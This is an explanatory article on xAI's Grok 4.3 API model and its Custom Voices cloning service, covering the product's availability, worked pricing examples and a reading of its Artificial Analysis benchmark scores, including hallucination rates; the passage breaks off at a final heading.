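# Grok 4.3 and Custom Voices: xAI's cheaper API model and its voice cloning

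## What xAI released and what has followed

Grok 4.3 is a large language model, an AI system that produces written replies to written requests. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made it available to software developers on April 30, 2026. Within about a day, xAI also launched Custom Voices, a service that copies a person's voice from a short recording so that a program can speak in it. Low prices were a large part of xAI's pitch for both. Grok 4.3 cost developers less than Grok 4.20, which xAI had released to them in March, and a copied voice costs no more to use than one of xAI's ready-made voices.

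### The company and its names

xAI has changed its name twice. Musk folded it into SpaceX, his rocket company, and it began trading as SpaceXAI. Then, on October 4, 2026, Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) links the decision to President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Musk gave no date for the switch. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, noted that it came only months after the consolidation with SpaceX. By mid-November the company's developer documentation carried the newest name throughout, even in entries from 2024, when the company was plain xAI. Amazon, Google and Oracle all list Grok 4.3 under xAI, and that is the easiest of the three names to keep to.

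By the time Grok 4.3 was released, Musk's co-founders had left xAI and rival models had overtaken Grok, according to VentureBeat's launch article, *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price*. Developers choosing on quality alone had better-regarded options, which probably explains why the headline was about price.

### Some terms

Developers use Grok 4.3 through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive replies. For example, a shop's help-desk program might send a customer's question along with the shop's own instructions, then display the reply. xAI bills the shop for each request, which includes the model name, grok-4.3.

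The bill depends on tokens, the words or parts of words in which models take in and produce text. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.3*, a guide for customers who use the model on Oracle's cloud, suggests allowing four characters per token.

Grok 4.3 has a context window of one million tokens. The context window is the most text a model can take into account in one request, including the instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents and the reply. On its *Grok 4.3* page, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, equates one million tokens to about 1,500 A4 pages of 12-point Arial.

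Grok 4.3 is also a reasoning model, which means it can write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps tend to help on hard problems, but they take time and add to the cost. Developers can control how much the model reasons with a setting called reasoning effort. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 16.26 seconds before the answer began at high effort, 11.35 at medium, 7.63 at low and 1.25 with reasoning off. A caller on a phone line would probably assume the call had dropped after 16 seconds of silence, though someone asking a legal research program about a contract may accept the wait.

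An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, choosing and using tools as it goes. To compare two companies' debts, for example, it might search the web for their accounts, run a short program to calculate the ratios, and search again if a figure was missing. Some tools run on xAI's servers, while others belong to the developer. The model calls the developer's tools by returning a structured request that the developer's software carries out, which is known as function calling.

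Text to speech software turns text into spoken audio, and speech to text software does the reverse. xAI also sells what it calls Speech to Speech, for programs that hold a live spoken conversation.

### Grok 4.3

Grok 4.3 accepts text and images and returns text. xAI's *Grok 4.3*, the model's page in the developer documentation, describes it as a fast, reliable model that is strong at using tools and following instructions, and lists four levels of reasoning effort: none, low, medium and high. The model can return answers in a fixed format that other software, such as a database, can process. As of July 2026, xAI allowed 37 requests a second and ten million tokens a minute. Oracle puts the model's knowledge cutoff at December 2025, so the model needs a search tool or a document in the prompt for anything later. xAI has not disclosed the model's size. It also has not published the weights,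 the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy, so customers have to use the model through xAI or a cloud company that offers it.

Some subscribers could use a beta of the model two weeks before developers got access. Chatly's *A Silent Drop From xAI* (2026) dates the beta to April 17, when it appeared unannounced in the list of models on Grok's website. Only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, at $300 a month, could use it. People on the $30 plan could see it in the menu but not select it. Chatly listed video input among the beta's new features, but xAI's documentation lists only text and images as inputs for the API version. Early write-ups of the beta are therefore a poor guide to what developers get.

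Sources differ slightly on the date of the main launch. Artificial Analysis gives April 30 for the model. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026), the company's developer changelog, lists Custom Voices under May 1 and has no entry for the launch of Grok 4.3. VentureBeat reported that xAI had released both products the night before its article. Most later dates mark when another company began to offer the model.

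### Custom Voices

Custom Voices completed a set of audio products that xAI had released over the spring. According to the release notes, xAI opened text to speech to developers on March 16, speech to text on April 15, and Grok Voice 1.0, a model for live conversation, on April 23. Until May 1, developers had to use the voices xAI supplied. Since then, they have been able to record a speaker, receive an identifier for the resulting voice, and use it in requests for either text to speech or live conversation. The announcement, *Custom Voices*, suggests customer-service agents with a brand's own voice, audiobooks that authors narrate without entering a studio, a chief executive's speech delivered in several languages, and voices for people who have lost the ability to speak. It also describes a two-stage check on the speaker's identity and states that customers cannot clone anyone else's voice.

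Accounts of how much audio the service needs are inconsistent. xAI mentions "a few seconds of audio" at the start of its announcement but later asks for about a minute of natural speech. VentureBeat wrote of a clip "as short as 120 seconds", but two minutes is the longest recording the service accepts. The mix-up may have come from xAI's promise of a finished voice in under two minutes.

### Where else the model was sold

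Many companies prefer to buy AI models through the cloud provider that already stores their data and puts all their charges on one invoice. Several of these providers began offering Grok 4.3 over the following weeks, though their terms differ from xAI's.

Among providers with a known start date, Google was the first to offer the model. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* lists it as available from May 27, 2026, in preview, the stage before a full release. Google caps the context window at 200,000 tokens (roughly 300 pages), a fifth of what xAI allows, so a team would have to split up longer case files. Google also accepts only 100 requests a minute, compared with 2,220 (37 a second) on xAI's own service.

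Amazon followed on June 15, adding Grok 4.3 to Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models (AWS, *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). xAI had not sold there before. Amazon recommended the model for customer support, web development, case-law research and questions about financial documents, and kept all four levels of reasoning effort. AWS's Bedrock documentation still listed the model in August.

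Oracle offers the full million-token window, but its playground, the web page where customers try out models, limits each reply to 131,000 tokens. The default limit is 600 tokens, and Oracle warns that the model may not respond to a complex task until the customer raises that limit.

Grok 4.3's availability on Azure is less clear. In May, Microsoft's Foundry catalogue included several xAI models, among them Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the latter with a 128,000-token context window. Azure customers planning to use Grok 4.3 may want to check first that the catalogue lists grok-4.3 and what its limits are.

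### Newer Grok models

Grok 4.3 was xAI's leading general model for about ten weeks. A specialised coding model, Grok Build 0.1, went into early access on May 19, and Grok 4.3's successor, Grok 4.5, arrived on July 8. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Grok 4.5 as the company's first release since it went public and bought Cursor, a startup that makes an AI coding tool, and as a product more for coding and agent work than for chat. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that xAI had trained the model with Cursor. European customers could not get it in xAI's API console until July 17.

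Grok 4.6 came out on August 12. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes it as an extension of Grok 4.5, with a longer supplementary training run and a focus on agents that keep working through long tasks. xAI also used Grok 4.5 to rewrite some of the new model's training data. After falling behind in the spring, the company had closed much of the gap by August. In the company's own comparison, Grok 4.6 scored one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's combined score.

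The third successor, Grok 4.7, came out on September 21. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), it has a new, larger base model, which is the model produced by the first and longest stage of training. xAI also trained it for longer with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, and weighted the tasks toward problems that take many hours.

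Musk had planned a faster pace. TMTPost's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*, a Chinese news brief from the end of June, reported Musk's post saying that SpaceX would release a new model, trained entirely from scratch, every month for the rest of 2026. One model came out in August and another in September, although xAI said Grok 4.6 was built on its predecessor. None came out in October, and as of November 13 the release notes listed no text model later than Grok 4.7.

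xAI has updated its voice products faster. It released Grok Voice 2.0 on July 29 and Grok Voice 3.0 on October 14, when it also declared version 2.0 deprecated, meaning that version is being phased out.

None of the three newer text models fully replaces Grok 4.3. They all cost more per token, and Grok 4.6 and 4.7 have context windows of 500,000 tokens, half the size of Grok 4.3's. Developers can turn off reasoning in Grok 4.3 to get an immediate reply, but the lowest reasoning setting on the newer models is "low". These differences matter most for very long documents and for simple, high-volume work, such as sorting messages or pulling names out of forms.

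### Whether Grok 4.3 is still available

Grok 4.3 was still on sale in late November 2026. xAI's October price list included it. Artificial Analysis labels the model deprecated and directs visitors to Grok 4.6, but the label affects only its own testing schedule. It now measures the model's speed every 18 hours instead of every six. These tests use xAI's API, so the API must still have been serving the model.

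The release notes contain no retirement notice for Grok 4.3. That is mildly reassuring, since xAI does announce retirements there, as it did on September 2 when it gave two months' warning that it would retire an image model. But the notes never recorded Grok 4.3's launch, so developers would be unwise to rely on them alone. Oracle publishes its own retirement dates, so its customers would need to check those as well.

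The image model's retirement also suggests what might happen to Grok 4.3. When the date came, xAI passed requests that used the old name to a newer model instead of rejecting them, and SpaceXSI said in its notes that developers did not need to change anything. Those customers paid less per image after the switch. If xAI handled Grok 4.3 the same way and charged the newer model's rates, software that uses Grok 4.3 would keep working but cost more to run.

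## Working out what a Grok 4.3 request costs

xAI charges for Grok 4.3 by the token, with one rate for the text a developer sends and a higher one for the text the model writes. Cached input, which is text that xAI has processed recently and can reuse, gets a large discount. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, worked out from xAI's *Pricing*, the company's October 2026 price list.

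| Token type | Standard | Prompt of 200,000 tokens or more | Batch | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.25 | $2.50 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.16 | $0.40 |
| Output | $2.50 | $5.00 | $2.00 | $5.00 |

The batch column is for requests that can wait in a queue, and the priority column is for requests that are processed ahead of others. Both columns apply to prompts under 200,000 tokens.

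An ordinary request costs:

(new input tokens × $1.25 + cached input tokens × $0.20 + output tokens × $2.50) ÷ 1,000,000

Input includes the developer's instructions, any documents or images, and the conversation so far, which counts again with every new message. Output includes the answer and the reasoning before it. xAI charges separately for most of its built-in tools, such as web search.

Write-ups from the launch may leave out the cached and long-prompt rates. xAI added these to its main price tables only on July 14, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation.

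Artificial Analysis also publishes a single blended price for Grok 4.3 of $0.64 per million tokens, which assumes that 70% of tokens are cached input, 20% are new input and 10% are output. If all the input were new, the price would be about $1.38, so the blended price is a better estimate for long conversations than for one-off questions.

### The size of the price cut

When Grok 4.3 came out, Grok 4.20 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The cuts were therefore:

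- Input: ($2.00 − $1.25) ÷ $2.00 = 37.5%
- Output: ($6.00 − $2.50) ÷ $6.00 = 58.3%

Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) gives both exact figures but rounds them to 40% and 60% in its headline. The Decoder's *xAI drops Grok 4.3 with steep price cuts* also uses the rounded figures.

The rounding affects the saving less than the length of the model's output does. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Grok 4.3 produced about 44% more output tokens than Grok 4.20. At that rate, output that used to cost $6 would cost 1.44 × $2.50 = $3.60, a saving of 40% instead of 58.3%. Developers with different tasks will see a different increase, and some may see none. xAI has since lowered Grok 4.20's rates to match Grok 4.3's, so developers who switch now don't get the original saving.

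### Reasoning effort

xAI charges for reasoning tokens at the output rate. Developers get only a summary of Grok 4.3's reasoning, so they cannot judge its cost from the text they see. xAI's *Reasoning*, a guide for developers, suggests uses for each effort level. The table sets them beside Artificial Analysis's late-November waits, rounded to the nearest second.

| Effort | Uses xAI suggests | Wait before the answer begins |
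|---|---|---|
| None | Simple tasks that need a near-instant reply | 1 second |
| Low (default) | General agent work and tool use | 8 seconds |
| Medium | Complex data analysis, long documents | 11 seconds |
| High | Hard mathematics, multi-step logic | 16 seconds |

Setting Grok 4.3's reasoning effort to "none" turns reasoning off completely, though some accounts suggest that reasoning is compulsory. The Decoder wrote that the model "thinks" before answering every request, and AWS's Bedrock documentation calls the reasoning "always-on" in the same sentence that lists "none" as a setting. The confusion probably comes from the default, which is low effort, so a developer who leaves the setting out still pays for reasoning. xAI's newer models default to high, so anyone who switches to one without choosing a level may see a larger jump in reasoning.

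The waits are only a rough guide. According to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, each figure averages several kinds of work, from prompts of about 1,000 tokens to prompts of 100,000 and agent tasks, so a chat program with short prompts may well respond faster. The results also change over time. Two other readings were 15.42 and 13.38 seconds at high effort, and 5.69 and 6.10 seconds at low effort.

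#### Example: a short chat reply

Suppose a shop's help-desk program sends 600 tokens of instructions and question, and the model's answer is 150 tokens long. With reasoning off, the reply costs:

- Input: 600 × $1.25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.000750
- Output: 150 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.000375
- Total: $0.001125

The number of reasoning tokens varies from question to question, but Artificial Analysis's measurements allow a rough estimate. At low effort, the answer starts about 6.4 seconds later than with reasoning off, and the model writes about 69 tokens a second. That makes about 440 reasoning tokens:

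- Input: 600 × $1.25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.000750
- Output: (150 + 440) × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.001475
- Total: $0.002225

The customer sees an answer of the same length, but the shop pays nearly twice as much. The same method gives about 1,140 reasoning tokens at high effort, for a total of $0.003975 per reply. Over a million replies, the shop would pay $1,125 with reasoning off, $2,225 at low effort and $3,975 at high effort. Easy questions probably need less reasoning than this, so the shop would do best to test each level on a few hundred real questions first.

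Developers can also limit the cost of a single reply by setting max_output_tokens, which caps reasoning and answer tokens together, according to *Responses*, xAI's reference page for its main text interface. The default limit is 128,000 tokens, or $0.32 of output at the standard rate. A much lower limit protects against unexpectedly long output, but the model may reach it while reasoning and not finish its answer.

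### Prompts of 200,000 tokens or more

Once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, xAI doubles the price of every token in the request, including the first 200,000 and the model's output.

#### Example: just under and just over the threshold

An analyst sends a set of company filings and gets 2,000 tokens of output, including reasoning. If the prompt is 199,000 tokens long, the request costs:

- Input: 199,000 × $1.25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.24875
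- Output: 2,000 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00500
- Total: $0.25375

If the analyst adds a few pages and the prompt grows to 201,000 tokens, it costs:

- Input: 201,000 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.50250
- Output: 2,000 × $5.00 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.01000
- Total: $0.51250

Making the prompt 1% longer doubles the bill. Cutting a contents page or a duplicate appendix would save the analyst about 26 cents per request. Splitting the filings into two requests of 100,500 tokens, each with 2,000 tokens of output, would cost $0.26125 in total. However, neither request would include all the filings, so splitting works for extracting figures from each filing but poorly for finding contradictions between them.

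Leaving a margin below the 200,000-token threshold is sensible. Oracle's ratio of four characters per token puts the threshold at about 800,000 characters, but that ratio is only an average. xAI's pages also differ slightly on where the higher rate begins. The price list applies it from exactly 200,000 tokens, while *Usage & Pricing*, a guide to caching charges, applies it only above that number.

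Cached tokens also count toward the 200,000-token threshold, so a long conversation can cross it even if nobody attaches a large document. After that, xAI charges the higher rates for each new message unless the developer's software shortens the history.

### Repeated prompts and caching

Many programs send the same long text repeatedly, such as a product manual or a set of instructions. xAI temporarily stores, or caches, the processed form of recent prompts. When a new prompt starts with the same text, xAI can reuse that work and charge $0.20 per million tokens for that text instead of $1.25, a discount of 84%. Caching does not affect the answer.

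#### Example: twenty questions about one manual

A program sends a 50,000-token manual with each of 20 questions. Each question is 100 tokens long, and each reply uses 500 tokens of output, including reasoning. Without caching, every request costs:

- Input: 50,100 × $1.25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.062625
- Output: 500 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.001250
- Total: $0.063875, or $1.2775 for all 20

With caching, the first request still costs $0.063875, because xAI has nothing to reuse yet. Each of the other 19 costs:

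- Cached input: 50,000 × $0.20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.010000
- New input: 100 × $1.25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.000125
- Output: 500 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.001250
- Total: $0.011375, or $0.216125 for the 19

All 20 questions then cost $0.28, a saving of 78%.

To get this saving reliably, a developer has to send related requests to the same server, because each server keeps its own cache and a repeated prompt that goes to a different one costs the full rate. xAI's *Maximizing Cache Hits* recommends doing this by attaching an identifier to the requests. The identifier goes in the `prompt_cache_key` field in Responses and in the `x-grok-conv-id` header in Chat Completions, an older interface that many programs still use.

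The order of the prompt matters too. xAI's *Best Practices & FAQ* advises putting fixed text first and never editing earlier messages, because any change breaks the match. A program that puts the current time on the first line would lose the discount on the whole manual, but putting that line after the manual would avoid this. xAI can also clear its cache at any time. Each missed discount on this manual adds about five cents, so a budget that assumes every request gets the discount will be too low.

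### Batch and priority processing

The Batch API takes 20% off every token rate for Grok 4.3 and suits work that doesn't need an immediate response. If the shop used it to answer a backlog of a million messages with reasoning off, the cost would fall from $1,125 to $900. Batch requests also don't count toward xAI's rate limits.

According to xAI's *Batch API*, most batch requests finish within 24 hours, but the company does not guarantee it. Each uploaded file can hold up to 50,000 requests, so the shop would need 20 files. A single invalid line cancels the whole batch, so it is worth testing a small file first.

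Amazon offers a larger discount for work that isn't urgent. Its standard rates for Grok 4.3 match xAI's, except in its government cloud, and its Flex tier costs half the standard rate. The same million messages would cost $562.50 on Flex. Amazon's price table also lists no separate rate for long prompts, although it is worth confirming this with a test request before moving a large job.

Priority processing doubles every token rate in return for a place ahead of standard requests. Amazon's equivalent costs 75% extra. Tech Dev Notes recorded that xAI added the option to its documentation in June. According to xAI's *Priority Processing*, the higher rate applies only if the response confirms that the request received priority. If there was no priority capacity, the request still goes through at the standard price.

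If a chat program is slow, it is better to try lowering the reasoning effort first. Priority processing can shorten the wait in a busy period, but the model still does all its reasoning, and the price of the low-effort reply would double from $0.002225 to $0.00445. Turning reasoning off would cut both the wait and the cost, but it is suitable only if the answers are still good enough.

### The fee for blocked requests

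xAI charges $0.05 for a request through Responses if its system finds a violation of the usage guidelines before the model starts to write. If the model has already written a reply, xAI charges for that reply in the usual way.

The five-cent fee for a blocked request would pay for about 44 of the shop's replies with reasoning off. The fee hardly matters for an internal tool, but a program open to the public could attract people who test its limits. A thousand blocked requests would cost $50. The operator could screen messages or limit how many each user can send.

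### Checking the bill against the usage data

Each response includes a usage record with token counts and the exact amount charged, which is in a field called cost_in_usd_ticks. Ten billion ticks make one dollar. xAI's *Cost Tracking* states that the amount includes discounts and the cost of any built-in tools. Each amount covers one request, so a program has to add them up to get the cost of a conversation.

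A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Return inference cost in cost_in_usd_ticks*, reproduces a real record from xAI. It does not name the model, but Grok 4.3's rates match the charge exactly. The prompt had 151 tokens, of which 128 were cached. The model wrote 594 reasoning tokens and an answer of only four:

- New input: 23 × $1.25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00002875
- Cached input: 128 × $0.20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00002560
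- Output: 598 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00149500
- Total: $0.00154935, or 15,493,500 ticks

Reasoning made up 96% of the bill. It would have been easy to miss, because the completion_tokens field showed only the four tokens of the answer. Anyone who calculated the cost from that field would have got about one twenty-fourth of the real amount. Saplin, in *Grok 3 API*, described the same problem with an earlier xAI model and found that two common programming libraries did not correct for it.

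Always adding the reasoning tokens would double-count them in some records, which already include them in the output count. In a sample response on Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* page, the 3,159 output tokens include 2,704 for reasoning. Counting those twice would make the estimate 53% too high. The sample in xAI's own Responses reference uses the same field names but leaves reasoning tokens out of the output count.

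Subtracting the prompt tokens from total_tokens gives the right output count in all these records. In the forum example, 749 − 151 = 598. One exception is xAI's legacy interface for software written for Anthropic's models, where, according to Tech Dev Notes, the input count leaves out cached tokens. The amount in ticks is better for accounting, and the token counts mainly help explain why a request cost what it did.

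| Likely mistake | Sign in the response |
|---|---|
| Simple work is running with reasoning on | reasoning_tokens is above zero |
| The prompt has reached the long-prompt rate | input_tokens or prompt_tokens is 200,000 or more |
| Caching is not working | cached_tokens stays at zero after the first request |
| Background work is paying for priority | service_tier is "priority" |
| The model is using paid tools unexpectedly | num_server_side_tools_used is above zero |

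The record can be missing when a program streams replies, displaying the text as the model writes it. With OpenAI's programming library, which also works with xAI's models, the developer has to request usage data, and the cost arrives only at the end of the stream. Vercel's AI SDK, another popular library, did not pass on the cost field as of October.

The Usage Explorer page in xAI's console shows a whole team's spending. Administrators can group costs by API key, the credential a program uses to identify itself, or filter them by model and token type, according to *pages/console/usage.md* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' copy of the instructions. A team that uses separate keys for testing and for live customers can tell whether a sudden rise in spending came from a developer's experiment or from the product.

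## Reading the Artificial Analysis scores

On April 30, 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.3 a score of 53 on its Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on several tests into one number. That score is now out of date because the tests became harder, and by August the equivalent was about 38. The individual results are more useful for choosing a model, especially those for customer support and factual reliability, though some are easy to misread.

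### What the Index measured

Version 4.0 of the Index ran from January to June 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it had four categories, each worth 25% of the score. They covered ten tests:

| Category | Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Complete work tasks from 44 occupations and hand in the files |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Fix a simulated customer's phone problem |
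| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Carry out software and system tasks by typing commands |
| Coding | SciCode | Write code for scientific research problems |
| General | AA-LCR | Answer questions about long documents |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, and decline to answer when unsure |
| General | IFBench | Follow precise instructions about the form of an answer |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions from many subjects |
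| Science | GPQA Diamond | Answer science questions that PhD experts get right 65% of the time |
| Science | CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems |

Grok 4.3's score of 53 on the Index is an average of different kinds of measures. Most are percentages, but one is a rating from head-to-head comparisons, so 53 is not the percentage of questions it got right.

The Index also leaves out some things a buyer may care about. Its tests are mainly in English, so a company that serves customers in Japanese would need other evidence. The documents in AA-LCR run from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, at most a tenth of Grok 4.3's context window, so a good score there doesn't guarantee that the model can understand a million-token prompt.

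Grok 4.3 scored 53 in April, 4 points more than the latest version of Grok 4.20 and just above Meta's Muse Spark and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was competitive, but not one of the leaders. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the rankings from June 7, lists it 12th of 85 models, with a score of 53.2, about eight points behind Claude Opus 4.8.

However, Grok 4.3 was unusually fast for its score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) first published the average time per task, in mid-June, Grok 4.3 took 1.5 minutes at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 13.5 minutes at its maximum setting. Those times cover only the model's writing, so a job that also waits for searches or other software would take longer.

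### Office work

Grok 4.3's biggest improvement was on GDPval-AA, which uses work tasks collected by OpenAI. Each model gets a web search tool and a computer on which it can run code, then produces finished files. An AI judge compares two models' files for the same task, with the models' names hidden, and picks the better set. The results of many such comparisons determine each model's Elo rating, a type of rating also used in chess.

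Grok 4.3's rating was 1500, up 321 points from Grok 4.20's 1179 and higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. It was still 276 points below the rating of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap between two Elo ratings gives the lower-rated model's expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

For Grok 4.3 against GPT-5.5:

- 276 ÷ 400 = 0.69
- 10^0.69 = 4.90
- 1 ÷ (1 + 4.90) = 0.17, or 17%

The judge would therefore prefer Grok 4.3's work about one time in six. By the same formula, Grok 4.3 would beat Grok 4.20 about 86% of the time. A win only means that the judge preferred one submission, and both or neither might be good enough to send to a client.

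The ratings are best treated as approximate, for two reasons. Under version 4.0, a single model judged the work, at first Gemini 3 Pro Preview and later Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so any bias in its judgments could have affected every result. Artificial Analysis replaced it with a panel of three models in June. The tests also used Artificial Analysis's own search and code tools, and the same model may produce better or worse work with xAI's built-in tools.

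Ratings from before and after June are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed the scale so that 1000 represents the performance of human experts. GPT-5.5 was rated 1776 on the old scale and 1531 on the new one. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) gives Grok 4.5 a rating of 1543 on the new scale, while Grok 4.3's 1500 is on the old one, so the real improvement was probably much larger than the 43-point difference.

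### Customer support and following instructions

On τ²-Bench Telecom, Grok 4.3 scored 98%, 5 points higher than Grok 4.20. The test has 114 cases in which a customer, played by a second AI model, reports a fault with phone service, mobile data or picture messages. The model being tested acts as the support agent. It has to talk the customer through some steps and carry out others itself, and it succeeds only if the simulated phone works at the end. Each model tries every case three times.

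A score of 98% is excellent, but several models were close to the maximum by then, including GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which Artificial Analysis described as level with Grok 4.3. In June, τ³-Banking, a harder test that is set in a bank, replaced this test in the Index. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on it in early July, at 33%. For a developer building a support agent, the 98% is a sign that Grok 4.3 can handle structured fault-finding, but it doesn't mean the model will resolve 98% of real calls.

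Grok 4.3 scored 81% on IFBench, the same as Grok 4.20. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise requirements for its output, using 58 kinds of requirement that software can check by rule. The model still failed about one time in five. If another program has to read the output, using the model's fixed-format option is safer than describing the format in the prompt.

IFBench left the Index in June too. The best models were scoring so similarly that it no longer helped to tell them apart.

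### Does Grok 4.3 make things up less often?

AI models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false information as fact. xAI promotes Grok 4.3's low hallucination rate, citing its results on AA-Omniscience.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out how the test works. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. They are hard enough that only an expert would be likely to know the answers. The model has no search tool and no documents, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. Another model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. There are three scores:

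- Accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ all questions that the model did not get right
- Net score = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) ÷ all questions

Grok 4.3's accuracy was 8 percentage points higher than Grok 4.20's, but its non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) was 8 points lower. When Grok 4.3 did not answer correctly, it was more likely than Grok 4.20 to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

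#### Example: one hundred questions

Grok 4.3 had an accuracy of 35% and a hallucination rate of 25%. Out of 100 questions, that means:

- Correct: 35
- Not correct: 100 − 35 = 65
- Incorrect: 65 × 25% = 16
- Partially correct or not attempted: 65 − 16 = 49

Grok 4.3 gave about 51 definite answers, not counting partial ones, and got 16 of them wrong. The share of its answers that were false was therefore 32%, not 25%. Everyday questions are easier than these, so the error rate in normal use should be lower.

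The table repeats the calculation for other models. The figures for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 come mainly from a May compilation by CodingFleet, which sells AI coding tools. Grok 4.20's accuracy and net score are worked out from the 8-point change. Because of rounding, some rows do not add up exactly.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of definite answers that were wrong | Net score |
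|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 17% | 12 | 31% | 15 |
| Grok 4.3 | 35% | 25% | 16 | 32% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 36% | 19 | 29% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22 | 29% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37 | 39% | 20 |

Grok 4.3 gave fewer wrong answers than the three rivals from larger companies, mostly because it declined to answer far more questions. When it did answer, it was about as reliable as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more reliable than GPT-5.5.

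#### xAI's claim

On June 17, xAI's *Grok on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) ranked Grok 4.3 first on AA-Omniscience, with "the lowest hallucination rate among frontier models". A footnote limits the comparison to "major frontier labs".

The claim about the hallucination rate holds against the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in the table, but not against every model. Grok 4.20, xAI's own earlier model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard just before Grok 4.3 came out. CodingFleet also lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max at 22.9%, slightly lower than Grok 4.3, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro was level with Grok 4.3 at about 25%. The footnote may exclude the Chinese companies' models, but it is very unlikely to exclude xAI's own.

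"First on AA-Omniscience" is more misleading. It is true only of the hallucination rate, and only within the group xAI chose. On the net score, which counts both knowledge and errors, Grok 4.3 was behind all three rivals in the table. Others who repeat the claim also tend to leave out the footnote. *Introducing Grok on Amazon Bedrock*, a post Jiang wrote with Amazon staff, omits it, although it does attribute the result to xAI.

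#### Using the result

A model that declines to answer is most useful when something else can take over. A legal research program could search a database whenever Grok 4.3 declined to answer a question about a case, and a help desk could pass the question to a person. Jackson and colleagues suggest this sort of use for cautious models with limited knowledge. Without such a fallback, customers may find the model unhelpful, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's wider knowledge could justify its six additional wrong answers per hundred.

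The test does not measure how often a model misreads a contract in the prompt or misreports a web page it has found. Developers whose programs supply the model with facts should test for those errors directly. Copying the test's instruction to answer only when confident also makes sense, since Grok 4.3 may guess more without it.

Upgrading to Grok 4.5 may not suit anyone who chose Grok 4.3 for its caution. Grok 4.5's accuracy was much higher, at 52%, but its hallucination rate was 54%. Per 100 questions, it gave 17 more right answers than Grok 4.3 and about 10 more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis commented that larger models commonly contain more knowledge but also answer more confidently, and Musk has said Grok 4.5 is three times the size of its predecessor. Hallucination rates have also varied widely among other Grok models. Grok 4, tested in 2025, had a rate of 64%. In March 2026, The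 Decoder reported that Grok 4.20 had set a record low of 22%, and a revised version later reached 17%.

### What the cost of the tests reveals

Artificial Analysis spent $395 running the whole Index on Grok 4.3, about 20% less than on Grok 4.20. That implies the Grok 4.20 run cost about $494 ($395 ÷ 0.8).

That saving is smaller than the price cuts would suggest. Even with 44% more tokens, Grok 4.3's output should have cost 40% less, and the same amount of input would have cost 37.5% less. The total should therefore have fallen to about $300 regardless of the mix of input and output, but the actual bill was nearly $100 higher.

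The likeliest explanation is that Grok 4.3 used more input as well. This is an inference, since the launch figures give the change in output tokens but not in input tokens. The size of the increase depends on how much of the old bill was for input. If it was half, or $247, the calculation is:

- New output cost: $247 × 0.60 = $148
- New input cost: $395 − $148 = $247
- Change in input tokens: ($247 ÷ $1.25) ÷ ($247 ÷ $2.00) = 1.6, an increase of 60%

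Even if almost all of the old bill was for input, the increase would have to be about 28% (0.8 ÷ 0.625 = 1.28).

Agent tasks could account for this. An agent sends the conversation so far to the model at every step, so a model that takes more steps uses more input, even on the same task. Some of Grok 4.3's higher GDPval-AA rating may come from taking more steps. More of its prompts may also have passed 200,000 tokens, where xAI's rates double.

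Developers comparing the two models on agent work need to measure input as well as output. Caching should reduce the extra cost. Artificial Analysis didn't include cached input in its cost figures until June, so the $395 is probably more than a developer with good caching would have paid.

### Why 53 is no longer the score

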